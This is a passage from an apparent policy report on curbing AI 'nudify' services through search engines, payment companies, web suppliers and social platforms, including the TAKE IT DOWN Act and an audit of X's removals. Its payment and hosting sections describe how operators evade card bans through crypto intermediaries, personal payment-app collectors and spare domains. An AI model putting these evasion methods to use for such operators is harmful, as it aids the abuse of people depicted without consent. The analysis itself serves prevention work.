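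The same researchers asked six AI chatbots, including Grok, for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. This was a small test with a single kind of request, but it shows that companies can recognise the question and decline to answer it. Some of these companies, including Google and Microsoft, also run the search engines that did answer it. A search engine cannot just refuse, because journalists, parents and victims use the same words. It could still remove the tools and the articles that promote them, and show news and sources of help instead.

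Few people seem to reach nudify sites through search engine adverts. Of 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites, only 1,406 came through paid search. Either search engines block such adverts or the sites do not buy them because ordinary results bring visitors for free.

### What closing each route could achieve

The figure of 161 million visits is an estimate by the analytics firm SimilarWeb for December 2025 to February 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's breakdown of these visits by source shows how much each measure could reduce traffic. Search engines and advertising platforms cannot directly prevent the 84.5 million visits (52.5 per cent) made by people who typed the address or used a bookmark.

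The third column of the table shows how much visits would fall if a company closed its route completely and everyone who used it gave up. The other columns show the fall if some of those people typed the address instead. If a route brings a share *s* of visits and a fraction *r* of its users return directly, visits fall by *s* × (1 − *r*).

| Route closed | Visits (millions) | Fall in visits if nobody returns | Fall if half return directly | Fall if four in five return directly |
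|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 40.3 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Links from other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Display adverts | 4.4 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| All four | 76.4 | 47.5% | 23.7% | 9.5% |

Search engines could therefore do far more than advertising platforms to reduce visits to these sites. They could probably also reduce visits from links on other websites (the second row), because many of those links are in articles that rank high in search results. If those articles disappeared from the results, fewer people would reach the links. Search and links from other websites together account for 41 per cent of visits.

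Over a longer period the effect could be larger than the table suggests, because many direct visitors first found the site by another route. If every direct visitor had first arrived by one of the four routes, in the same proportions as the other visits, search would account for 40.3 of every 76.4 visits, or 53 per cent. Closing that route would eventually remove that share, as existing users stopped visiting and nobody replaced them. On the same assumption, links from other websites would account for 34 per cent, social media for 8 per cent and display adverts for 6 per cent. These are upper limits, because some people hear of a site from a friend, and analytics firms often record a click on a link in a private message as a direct visit.

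Adverts remain a small share on either calculation, but they are still worth blocking. The figures cover only websites, so they miss people who go from an advert on Instagram to an app store. Adverts can also reach people who were not looking for such a tool. If Clarke is right that easy opportunities draw in people with no earlier intention to offend, visits that begin with an advert may be easier to prevent than those that begin with a search, when the person already has the tool in mind.

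The calculation also counts each visit a site loses as a visit prevented. But the ten sites are among 181 that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found, and if a search engine removed only those ten, many of their visitors would go to the other 171. To get near the figures in the table, the search engine would have to remove nudify tools as a category and keep checking for new ones, as the app stores need to do with their listings.

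## Payment companies and web hosts: cutting the income and infrastructure of nudify services

The operators of the 181 nudify sites rely on other companies to collect money and keep the sites online. Most of these companies are ordinary businesses that also serve customers such as bakeries and newspapers. A company that refuses to serve a nudify site disrupts the market, in Cornish and Clarke's terms, and it can do so without identifying anyone who uses the site.

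### How a nudify service makes money

Kaylee Williams, a doctoral student at Columbia University, found that 26 of 29 nudify apps had a free trial or a free tier (summarised in Bernard, 2025, *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps*). The free allowance is typically one to five images, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. After that, visitors can subscribe for about $10 to $20 a month or buy credits, which they exchange for images, in bundles of about $10 to $50. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes services that call their credits "gems" or "desires", much as a mobile game might.

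Operators also pay affiliates to bring in customers. An affiliate posts a personal link to the site and earns a share of what people who follow it spend. One site in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey offered affiliates up to 40 per cent and claimed to have paid out more than $2.6 million. If that is true, the customers they brought in spent at least $6.5 million. Graphika could not verify a matching claim by a prominent service, and operators who want to recruit affiliates have reason to exaggerate. About two-thirds of the apps in Williams's study also rewarded ordinary users for recruiting others, so a pupil who has run out of free images may be able to get more by sending his friends a link.

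The best-known estimate of the whole trade comes from *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a July 2025 review of 85 sites led by Lakatos for Indicator. It put revenue at up to $36 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the $3.9 billion that the apps on the Tech Transparency Project's October list had earned. Websites and apps are different businesses, but the gap is another reason to think that most of the $3.9 billion came from other uses of the apps.

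An operator's income matters even to users who never pay, because it covers the cost of their free images. Let *p* be the share of visitors who buy, *m* the amount each buyer spends, *a* the affiliate's share of that spending and *c* the cost of serving each visitor, including the free images. The operator's profit per visitor is *p* × *m* × (1 − *a*) − *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of visitors spend $10 each, affiliates take 40 per cent of the revenue and each visitor costs the operator five cents. The operator makes seven cents per visitor. If he loses card payments and half of his buyers give up, he makes one cent. If four in five give up, he loses 2.6 cents per visitor and has to raise prices, pay affiliates less or stop giving images away. Ending the free images would affect the pupil in the worked example, who was relying on them.

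### Who can refuse a card payment

When a buyer types in a card number, a payment processor such as Stripe collects the details and passes them to the merchant's bank, called the acquirer. The acquirer sends a request through the card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. That bank approves or declines the request within seconds, and if it approves, the money is transferred a few days later.

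| Company | What it can refuse | What it knows about the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bank | A single payment, or all payments to one type of business | The seller's name and a code for its type of business |
| Card network | A bank's right to process a type of sale, backed by fines | Complaints, and what the banks report |
| Merchant's bank | The seller's account | The seller's application, and the results of any checks |
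| Processor | The seller's account | Much the same, plus the checkout page |

The processor and the merchant's bank are best placed to act, because they accepted the operator as a customer and are supposed to know what he sells. The buyer's bank knows much less, since credits for a nudify site can look the same on its records as credits for a puzzle game. An operator can also lie about his business when he applies for an account, and a bank that doesn't check the website later may not notice. Card networks do not deal with sellers directly, but they can fine a bank or remove it from the network, and a bank will rarely risk that for one small merchant.

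### What the checkout pages hide

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue scanned all 181 sites for the names and software of payment companies. It found Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. These numbers probably overstate how many sites the companies serve, because the researchers did not check whether the payments worked, and 25 of the 27 Stripe detections were mentions in the text of a page rather than Stripe's own code. The researchers found no evidence that the companies knew about the sites.

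They then followed the payment process on 28 of the high-traffic sites. Card buttons there often led to an intermediary that takes the card payment, while the operator receives cryptocurrency. The buyer sees a familiar card form, and the card network treats the intermediary, which may have thousands of lawful customers, as the seller. Lakatos also found that some of the 85 sites accepted cards with the help of Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through another firm.

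Telegram, a messaging app, sells its own currency, Telegram Stars, through Apple's and Google's app stores. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, as did most of the nudify bots that run inside Telegram. Apple and Google ban nudify apps but process these purchases, and neither can easily tell what a buyer will spend the Stars on. Telegram can, because it runs the currency and hosts the bots, so it is the controller of this route.

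One site with more than a million visits a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also advertised for people to collect customers' payments through their personal payment-app accounts, for $1,000 to $5,000 a month. To the payment company, such a transfer looks like one person sending money to another.

A rule that bars nudify operators from holding card accounts will therefore miss the many that have none. To have much effect, it has to cover the intermediaries, which need a bank's approval to accept cards and could lose it. Using intermediaries also has drawbacks for operators, because the intermediaries take a fee and some buyers will hesitate when they find that they are buying cryptocurrency. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue regards the card logos as a way to win customers' trust, and operators would have little reason to display them if buyers were equally happy to pay in other ways.

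### Payment pressure in other illicit trades

The idea of attacking an illicit trade through its banks comes from research on junk email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected three months of spam containing nearly a billion links, traced the web addresses and servers behind them, and placed over 100 orders for the advertised medicines, replica watches and pirated software. The completed orders showed which banks took the money. Three banks handled payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller could replace a web address cheaply within minutes, but a new merchant account required fees, paperwork and days or weeks of waiting.

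*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examined what happened when brand owners complained to card networks about sellers of counterfeit medicines and software. Over two years, the researchers repeatedly placed test orders with these sellers. The complaints closed accounts, and steady pressure hurt software sellers more than pharmacy sellers. Some pharmacy sellers began screening customers to keep investigators from buying, which made the sellers harder to identify but presumably also lost them genuine sales.

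*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) comes closest to an experiment. Booters are services that take a website offline for a fee by flooding it with traffic. The researchers identified the PayPal accounts of a group of booters and reported them to PayPal, which investigated and restricted them. Before this, 70 to 80 per cent of the booters could take PayPal payments at any given time. The share fell to about 10 per cent, then varied between 10 and 30 per cent as some booters opened new accounts. There was no comparison group, but the fall was large and came soon after the reports. These figures measure the booters' ability to take PayPal payments, not the number of attacks.

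The same study suggests that a smaller share of users pay when a service takes only cryptocurrency. In leaked and scraped records from three booters, 15 and 23 per cent of registered users paid for a subscription at the two that had accepted PayPal, compared with fewer than 2 per cent at the third, which accepted only Bitcoin. The three services differed in other ways, and people are more used to cryptocurrency now than they were in 2015. Even so, if nudify customers behaved at all similarly, operators that could no longer take cards would lose far more than the 50 per cent of buyers in the milder example above.

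Nudify services differ from these trades in who has a reason to complain. A drug company can pay investigators to buy counterfeits all year, but a woman whose colleague has made a fake of her rarely knows which site he used. Someone else, such as a charity, a regulator or the card networks, would have to make the test purchases. This should be easier than testing apps, since an investigator can buy credits and see which company takes the money without making an image of anyone. The purchases would also have to continue indefinitely, because the booters that recovered did so by opening new accounts.

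### Cloudflare, Namecheap and the other web suppliers

A site also needs several technical services to stay online. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that a few companies supply most of them.

| Service | What it does | Largest suppliers among the 181 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Content delivery | Stands between visitors and the site's own server, speeds up pages and absorbs attacks | Cloudflare, 104 sites (58%) |
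| Page hosting | Stores the pages and sends them to visitors | Vercel, 28 sites (16%) |
| Domain registration | Leases the web address | Namecheap, 65 sites (36%); GoDaddy and Cloudflare, about 12% each |
| Security certificate | Confirms the site's identity to the visitor's browser | Google, 58%; Let's Encrypt, 31% |
| Tag management | Runs the site's tracking and advertising code | Google, 93 sites (51%) |

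The same companies appear in other counts. Lakatos found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 sites, and that 53 let users log in with a Google account. A study of sites that display the images, published in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety in September 2026, found them at 88 of 400 web addresses. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) lists the study's five dominant suppliers as Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton's email service. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), 38 of the 88 sites were dedicated to such images, so refusing all service to the other 50 would also remove a lot of unrelated material.

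Concentration gives these companies leverage only if operators cannot easily switch to a competitor. Cloudflare is the most prominent, but it mostly sits between visitors and a site hosted by another company. If it withdrew, an operator could sign up with a competitor, and visitors might notice only a short interruption. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue similarly says that the software most of these sites use lets operators move them quickly, and concludes that suppliers would have to act together.

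Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, studied what happened after Cloudflare and other companies withdrew their services from Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, in late 2022. The forum went on and offline for several weeks, and some of its activity moved to Telegram. Once the campaign against it lost momentum, the forum returned to its main address and its users soon came back.

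A supplier has more power when it holds something the operator cannot replace. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 with a notice that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently and that the loss of data made it impossible to continue. Nobody has publicly established who the provider was, and the owners may have had other reasons to stop. If the notice was accurate, losing the data forced the site to close, whereas Kiwi Farms survived after companies dropped it.

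A nudify site's web address is probably the part that is hard to replace. The ten most popular sites get more than half of their visits from people who go straight to the address, and most of the rest from search results and links that point to it. A registrar such as Namecheap can suspend the address and lock it to stop the operator from moving it to another registrar. The operator can open the same site under a new name within an hour, but old customers have to find it. Registrars have had less attention than Cloudflare, perhaps because their share is smaller, but an operator would probably lose more visitors from a suspended address than from a change of content delivery service.

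Operators prepare for this by keeping spare sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites closely and found signs of at least 12 groups running several addresses each, based mainly on identical site icons. Public registration records hid the owner in 80 per cent of cases, so outsiders have to rely on clues such as icons and contact addresses. A supplier, however, can see which of its customers' sites share a login or a payment method. It could close the whole group at once, much as app stores can ban a developer as well as an app.

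Publicity alone does not seem to make suppliers cut off nudify sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) checked ten of the top sites in October 2025, three months after Indicator's earlier review had named their suppliers. Five still used Cloudflare and six offered a Google login. The ten sites together received more than 10 million visits that month, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, Google told reporters covering the September 2026 study that it could not investigate without the specific addresses. Researchers have good reason not to publish lists of working sites, but they could send them to Google privately. Google could also search its own records for nudify sites that use its login.

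### Civitai and the ban on real people's likenesses

Civitai, a model-sharing site, is the clearest case of payment companies changing what a site offers. Its models were free, but it sold memberships and an on-site currency that users spent on generating images, and it needed card payments for both.

On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm and several fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money from them. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had still lost its card processor and would stop taking cards on 23 May. In May Civitai also banned models of real people altogether, citing new American and European laws as part of the reason, according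 to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Civitai's ban on likeness models therefore had at least two causes, payment pressure and the new laws on intimate images, and journalists had also been reporting on abuse through the site for some time. Payment pressure better explains the April changes, since the laws did not concern fetish content involving invented characters. It probably also explains why Civitai gave up its likeness models when it did, but nobody outside the company can separate the effect of payment pressure from that of the law.

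Users had time to prepare. They began organising an archive earlier in May, when Civitai hinted at further changes, and the company then gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The archive put more than 5,000 models back online on Hugging Face, equivalent to about 15 per cent of the 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The comparison is rough, because Civitai gained models after that count and users may have saved others elsewhere. Civitai could have prevented some of this copying by blocking downloads on the day it announced the ban.

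Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found that many models also moved suddenly after the April rules. They identified 23,947 image models on eight sites that their makers advertised for uses the sites' rules prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual ones. On 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, a large batch of listings copied from Civitai appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. But only 935 of the models studied, about 4 per cent, offered the likeness of a real person. The rest mainly produced sexual images of invented people or copied characters owned by someone else. The move also came a month before the likeness ban, so it is weak evidence about models used against real people.

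Wang and colleagues found that a quarter of the archive site's harmful models had copies stored on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could break many of the archive's download links by checking those accounts. Payment companies have less influence over Hugging Face because it does not depend on selling sexual images.

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) looked for effects among the people who make the images by analysing 282,154 posts from a 4chan community between June and November 2025. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August, and they suggest that users had moved their sharing to the forum after Civitai's ban. That is possible, but mentions could also rise because people ask for files more often when the files are harder to find. The data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so the researchers could not compare these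 mentions with the level before it.

Even with the archives, the ban removed a searchable catalogue of models of real people from the largest site of its kind. Determined users can still find a copy or train a model at home, but a casual user who would have searched Civitai for an actress now has to know where else to look. Models of private people are also less likely to have been archived.

### When payment companies become censors

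Payment companies can cut off nudify services with the same tools that have been driving lawful sexual work off the internet for years. In 2021 Mastercard began to require that adult sites check the age and consent of everyone shown and review material before publishing it. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 that the policy harmed sex workers who were doing nothing illegal. 404 Media's *Stripe forbids sex work but profits from non-consensual porn* reports that Stripe's rules excluded adult services while the company continued to do business with Civitai. The broad ban on sexual content thus shut out consenting adults without stopping the trade in other people's likenesses.

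In July 2025 the argument reached a much wider public through video games. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment companies to stop supporting games that depicted rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, then removed many sexual games and added a rule against content that might breach its payment companies' standards. Days later itch.io, which many independent developers use, hid all its adult work from search while it reviewed what its payment processors would accept. It later restored the free items.

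Nobody clearly took responsibility for removing the games. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, said its processors had cited a Mastercard rule about sales that could damage the brand. A developer whose game was removed could not tell whether to appeal to the shop, the processor, the bank or the card network. Unlike a court, a payment company can close an account with a form letter, without giving reasons or hearing the other side.

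Defenders of payment pressure on nudify services can reply that the games depicted invented characters, while nudify services make sexual images of real people who have not agreed. A rule could ban only sexual images made without the consent of the real person shown, which would not affect an adult who sells pictures of herself. This is a good answer in principle, but the companies have not applied their rules that way. In April, Civitai had to ban content depicting fetishes that harmed nobody, while models of real people remained available until May. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a second model-sharing site, when it gave in to its processors, restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities together.

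Payment companies have reasons to ban legitimate adult merchants along with nudify services. They earn little from any one adult merchant and may face fines, bad publicity and letters from state attorneys general if they keep the wrong one. To counter this, card networks could publish a specific rule against services that undress or sexualise people in uploaded photographs, require processors to state which rule a merchant broke, and let merchants appeal. An operator who sells undressing by the image would find it hard to win an appeal because his price list would be evidence that he broke the rule.

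General image editors are harder to judge because most of their customers don't use them to make nude images. If a payment processor closed an editor's account for lacking a filter, it would also hurt those customers, so setting a deadline for adding one is a better first step.

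## Social platforms: protecting photographs, removing images and identifying offenders

Cutting off a nudify site's payments or web address does not remove the pictures its customers have already made. Many customers share those pictures on social networks, and often took the original photographs from them. A network can protect photographs before anyone misuses them, remove fakes afterwards, and help the police find the people who posted them.

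### Protecting the source photograph

The picture that someone uploads to a nudify tool may be a yearbook portrait or a social media post, two examples given in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. The simplest protection is a private account, which shows pictures only to followers the owner has approved. This keeps out strangers, but many offenders know their targets, and a classmate or former partner is often an approved follower already. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, describes a survey of 1,700 people, 5 per cent of whom had made a deepfake of some kind. Of those, 34 per cent had made a sexual one of somebody they knew, and 14 per cent had made one of a stranger. These percentages represent only about 29 and 12 people, and some respondents probably did not admit to making one, so the ratio is rough.

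Networks also limit scraping, the bulk copying of pictures with software. They require visitors to log in, cap the number of profiles an account can view, and block computers that request pages too quickly. These limits could hinder an extortionist who searches thousands of profiles for targets, or someone collecting photographs to train a model, but they do not affect a man who saves one picture of a colleague.

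A more ambitious idea is to alter the photograph so that AI editing goes wrong. Most image editors begin with an encoder, a component that compresses the picture into a much shorter set of numbers, which the model then edits. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed with a system called PhotoGuard how to disrupt this. For a photograph *x*, they searched for a faint pattern of noise, δ, that makes the encoder *E* produce nearly the same numbers as it would for a plain grey picture:

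minimise ‖*E*(*x* + δ) − *E*(grey)‖², with no pixel changing by more than a small amount ε

People looking at the photograph notice little or no change, but the model starts from numbers that describe something close to a grey square, so its edit comes out distorted.

Noise of this kind has performed poorly in tests. In 2024 a team including the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested several such tools, which artists use to stop models from imitating their style, and found that simple, widely available image processing undid most of the protection. The following year another group built software that detects the noise in a picture and removes it. Both teams worked mainly with art, and a pupil with an app is much less persistent than someone training a model. But a nudify operator would have to find a way around the noise only once for all customers.

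Protective noise also has to be added before a photograph is posted. It then stays the same while the tools improve, and pictures already online have none. Nudify sites rarely disclose which model they use, so designers have to guess which encoder the noise should disrupt.

### Who bears the burden

Critics object that these measures ask women and girls to restrict themselves because of what men and boys might do. Some schools have offered to leave pupils' portraits out of the yearbook. A girl who accepts loses her place in it, with no consequence for a boy who might have misused her picture. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes the same problem on a larger scale, with victims withdrawing from the internet for fear of harassment. Advice to post less may also lead people to blame a victim who ignored it.

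A defender of situational prevention can answer that the theory gives most of the work to whoever runs the place, in this case the social network. The network can make teenagers' accounts private by default, hide their lists of friends, and stop its own AI tool from editing other people's photographs. X could have restricted Grok in this way before it began posting altered pictures. A girl gets these protections without doing anything, and she can still post. The network could also add protective noise to every upload, though the tests suggest this would achieve little.

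This answer works for defaults but not for the yearbook offer, under which the girl loses something and gains little protection, because a classmate can photograph her in the corridor. The defender should drop that measure. He can still say that a woman who wants a private account now should not have to wait until men's attitudes improve.

### Recognising a known image

Once somebody has made a fake, removing it reduces the offender's reward by taking away his audience. Hash matching lets companies do this without passing the picture around. The best-known service for adults is StopNCII, run by the charity behind Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, and it works as follows:

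1. The person depicted opens the StopNCII website and selects the image on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device calculates a hash, the image's digital fingerprint, and sends only the hash. The picture stays with her.
3. StopNCII adds the hash to a list that participating companies can download.
4. Each company calculates hashes for the pictures its users post and compares them with the list.
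5. If it finds a match, the company blocks the picture or has a moderator check it.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse imagery, offers a similar service called Take It Down for images of people under 18. The service predates the American law of the same name.

A common type of hash turns a picture into 256 ones and zeros that describe its pattern of light and dark. Saving the picture at lower quality changes few of them, so companies typically treat two pictures as the same if no more than about 30 of the 256 differ. If the digits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, about 128 would differ on average, and accidental matches would be extremely rare. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* that larger edits can still get a picture past the check.

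Generative AI exposes a more basic limit of hash matching, which is that a hash identifies a picture rather than the person in it. A nudify tool can make a new picture every time, nobody can list an image's hash without a copy of the image, and the victim may be the last person to see one. If a man makes ten fakes of a colleague and she finds one, hash matching can block that one but not the other nine. Searching for her face would catch new fakes, but the network would have to scan the faces in everybody's pictures, and the search would also flag her holiday photographs.

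Hash matching also works only if the company can examine the picture. It is therefore less effective in end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the sender and recipients can read, unless the check happens on their phones. Flynn's interviewees mostly shared by direct message, so hash matching may miss many images.

### An audit of what X did with reported fakes

Platforms had promised to remove such images long before any law required it. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether X did so. They generated nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and used face recognition and image searches to check that the pictures resembled nobody real. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts. The researchers reported 25 posts under X's rule against non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that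 requires platforms to remove pirated material promptly.

X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright, taking about 20 hours on average and at most 25, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. Over three weeks, it removed none of the 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity and took no action against the accounts that had posted those.

X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other, so the effective sample may be only five decisions in each group. Even so, if the two channels worked equally well, a split of five removals to none would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The audit's other limits matter more. It covered one platform, the pictures all showed young white women, and each post had only about eight views, so X may have treated popular posts differently. The nudity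 form also asked for official identification, which the copyright form did not, and this may have contributed to the failure.

Victims cannot always rely on copyright complaints instead. The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a woman may have no claim over a picture taken by a friend or a school photographer. The form also requires her name and street address, and X passes the complaint, including her address, to the person who posted the picture, who may want to frighten her. In a trial before the main audit, X also left up identical copies of a picture it had removed on copyright grounds, even when the same account had posted them.

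Other platforms may not do much better. SecurityBrief Asia reports a survey in which more than half of the victims who complained to platforms received no update. Of those who got an answer, half were told that the company had found no violation of its rules. So fewer than a quarter of the people who complained got a different answer.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the United States passed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove a reported image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer regulator that enforces this part of the Act. A request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement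 that the person believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication.

The duty covers services that mainly carry what their users post, including sites devoted to these images. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* notes that internet providers and email services are exempt, and that bikini and lingerie pictures fall outside the Act's definition of an intimate image. So much of what Grok posted in January would not qualify.

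The 48-hour limit gives the company little time, but most of the people who were going to see the picture may have seen it before the deadline. Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, and the 48 hours start only when the victim requests removal. Removal does more to reduce longer-term harm. Victims fear that an employer or new partner who looks them up will find the fake, and taking it down makes that less likely.

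Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms up to the day of the deadline and found a way to report deepfake nudes on all of them except Apple's App Store, which had no dedicated form. Some of the forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's seemed to require an account, which is awkward for victims who do not have one. Indicator also notes that many of these images circulate in private groups, where victims cannot see or report them.

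In *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith told companies to expect an immediate crackdown. The FTC's public steps have been milder, mostly letters and guidance. Its chairman wrote to 15 large companies shortly before the deadline, and the agency opened a website for complaints. In a September alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC asked victims to report platforms that had not acted after 48 hours. The chairman also asked companies to consider sharing hashes with NCMEC and StopNCII, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. Sharing is voluntary, so a fake that one network removes can still appear on another.

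The FTC also wrote to 12 nudify services, threatening civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). In its template for these letters, the FTC tells the recipient that its site lacks a process for removing images that appear on it, but that this is not a formal finding. The removal duty is poorly suited to such sites, since a site that sends the generated image only to the customer may have nothing on display to remove.

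Repeating the 2024 audit now and comparing the results would show whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act has changed X's behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that the Act's wording gives companies wide latitude over what counts as compliance.

### Britain's plan and Australia's experience

In February 2026 the British government announced a similar rule, with fines and blocking for services that fail to remove images within 48 hours. The criminologist Lisa Sugiura and her co-author Jason Nurse wrote that it would probably apply from the summer. The British plan goes further than the American Act because a victim would need to report an image only once. Hash matching would then remove it from several platforms and delete it whenever somebody tried to repost it.

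| Route | Who can use it | Time allowed | Copies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice (US) | Usually the photographer | "Promptly"; X took 13 to 25 hours | A separate report for each | The uploader learns the victim's name and address |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | The person depicted, or her agent | 48 hours from the request | Identical copies on the same platform | A new request to every platform |
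| Shared hash list | A person who has the image | None; the check can run before a post appears | Close copies on participating platforms | New images are not on the list |
| British plan | The person depicted | 48 hours | Copies on several platforms | New images need a new report |

All four routes require somebody, usually the victim, to find the image. Qiwei Li, the audit's lead author, makes this criticism of the American law in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), pointing out that survivors still have to search for their own abuse, document it, report it, and start again when it turns up on another site. The objection to photograph protection therefore applies to removal as well.

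A public body can contact platforms on a victim's behalf. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has run a scheme that does this since 2018. Burton, Minihan and Nicholas (2025), in *Regulating image-based abuse*, report that it sent 1,961 removal requests in its first five years, and that platforms removed all or some of the material in 89.9 per cent of cases. Partial removal may still leave a lot online. Reports to the scheme rose from 849 to 9,060 a year over the same period, so most reports did not lead to a removal request. Many of the reports concerned sexual extortion, where the offender may not have published anything yet.

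*Non-consensual intimate image distribution* (Huber, 2025), a study of cases from the Revenge Porn Helpline, found that successful removal depended on knowing how to deal with different types of platform. Huber criticises Britain's Online Safety Act for concentrating on the services with the most users, when some of the worst sites are small. A 48-hour removal rule is likely to have the same weakness, since a site that exists to humiliate women is unlikely to meet the deadline unless the regulator can block it.

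### False requests

Fast removal helps victims, but it also helps people who want to suppress lawful material. Techdirt criticizes the American Act for having no penalty for requests made in bad faith and no right of appeal for the person whose post is removed. A platform is not liable for wrongly removing a picture in good faith but risks a fine for wrongly keeping one, so its safest policy is to remove whatever people report. The critics worry most about sex workers and gay and transgender people, whose lawful pictures attract hostile complaints, and about political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he intended to use the law for himself.

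EFF, an American digital-rights group, adds that small sites will not have time to investigate, and that providers of encrypted messaging may receive requests they cannot carry out. It fears some would respond by giving up encryption.

Copyright law provides a precedent for the misuse of removal requests. In an opinion article, *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, Butler (2026) complains that politicians have used copyright notices to get critical news out of search results. The new Act would be harder to use against a newspaper article, because a false request has to claim that a picture is an intimate image of the person complaining, and a moderator, if the company employs one, can check that at a glance. Nude pictures are much harder to judge when consent is uncertain. A former partner could pretend to be the woman in a picture she chose to publish,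 and a company with 48 hours to act might not find out.

These complaints are mostly predictions. The Act does not require platforms to publish figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many requests are false. Techdirt suggests that companies report how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how many pictures they later restore. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, notes that there is firmer moral and legal agreement about sexual images made without consent than about other deepfakes. Critics and supporters disagree mainly about procedure, and a right of appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests would meet much of the objection without slowing the first removal.

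### Why the chance of being caught matters most

Removing an image reduces the offender's reward, but he can usually make another. Identifying him increases the risk he faces. Research on deterrence has found fairly consistently that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the penalty, and the criminologist Daniel Nagin reached the same conclusion in reviewing it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one offender in a thousand goes to prison for two years. That averages about 18 hours in prison per offender. Doubling the sentence raises the average to 35 hours, but this makes no difference to a man who thinks he will never be caught. If he thinks there is one chance in ten that the woman and his employer will learn what he did, he may well stop, even if no court is involved. For the mundane offenders that Cornish and Clarke describe, exposure is probably most of the punishment,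 and it comes with being caught, whatever the sentence.

Offenders' risk of being caught appears low because few victims go to the police. According to the NPCC, only 4 per cent of people who reported abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline also did so. The figure for all victims could be higher, since people who go straight to the police may never call the helpline. It could also be lower, since many victims contact nobody and some never learn that a fake exists. Nobody can calculate the detection rate without knowing how many offences take place.

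One reason victims do not report is that strangers in a police station and a courtroom will look at the picture. British police are exploring the use of hashes in investigations, so that officers and prosecutors could work from a description of the image instead of the image itself. This would make reporting easier without requiring anything of the victim.

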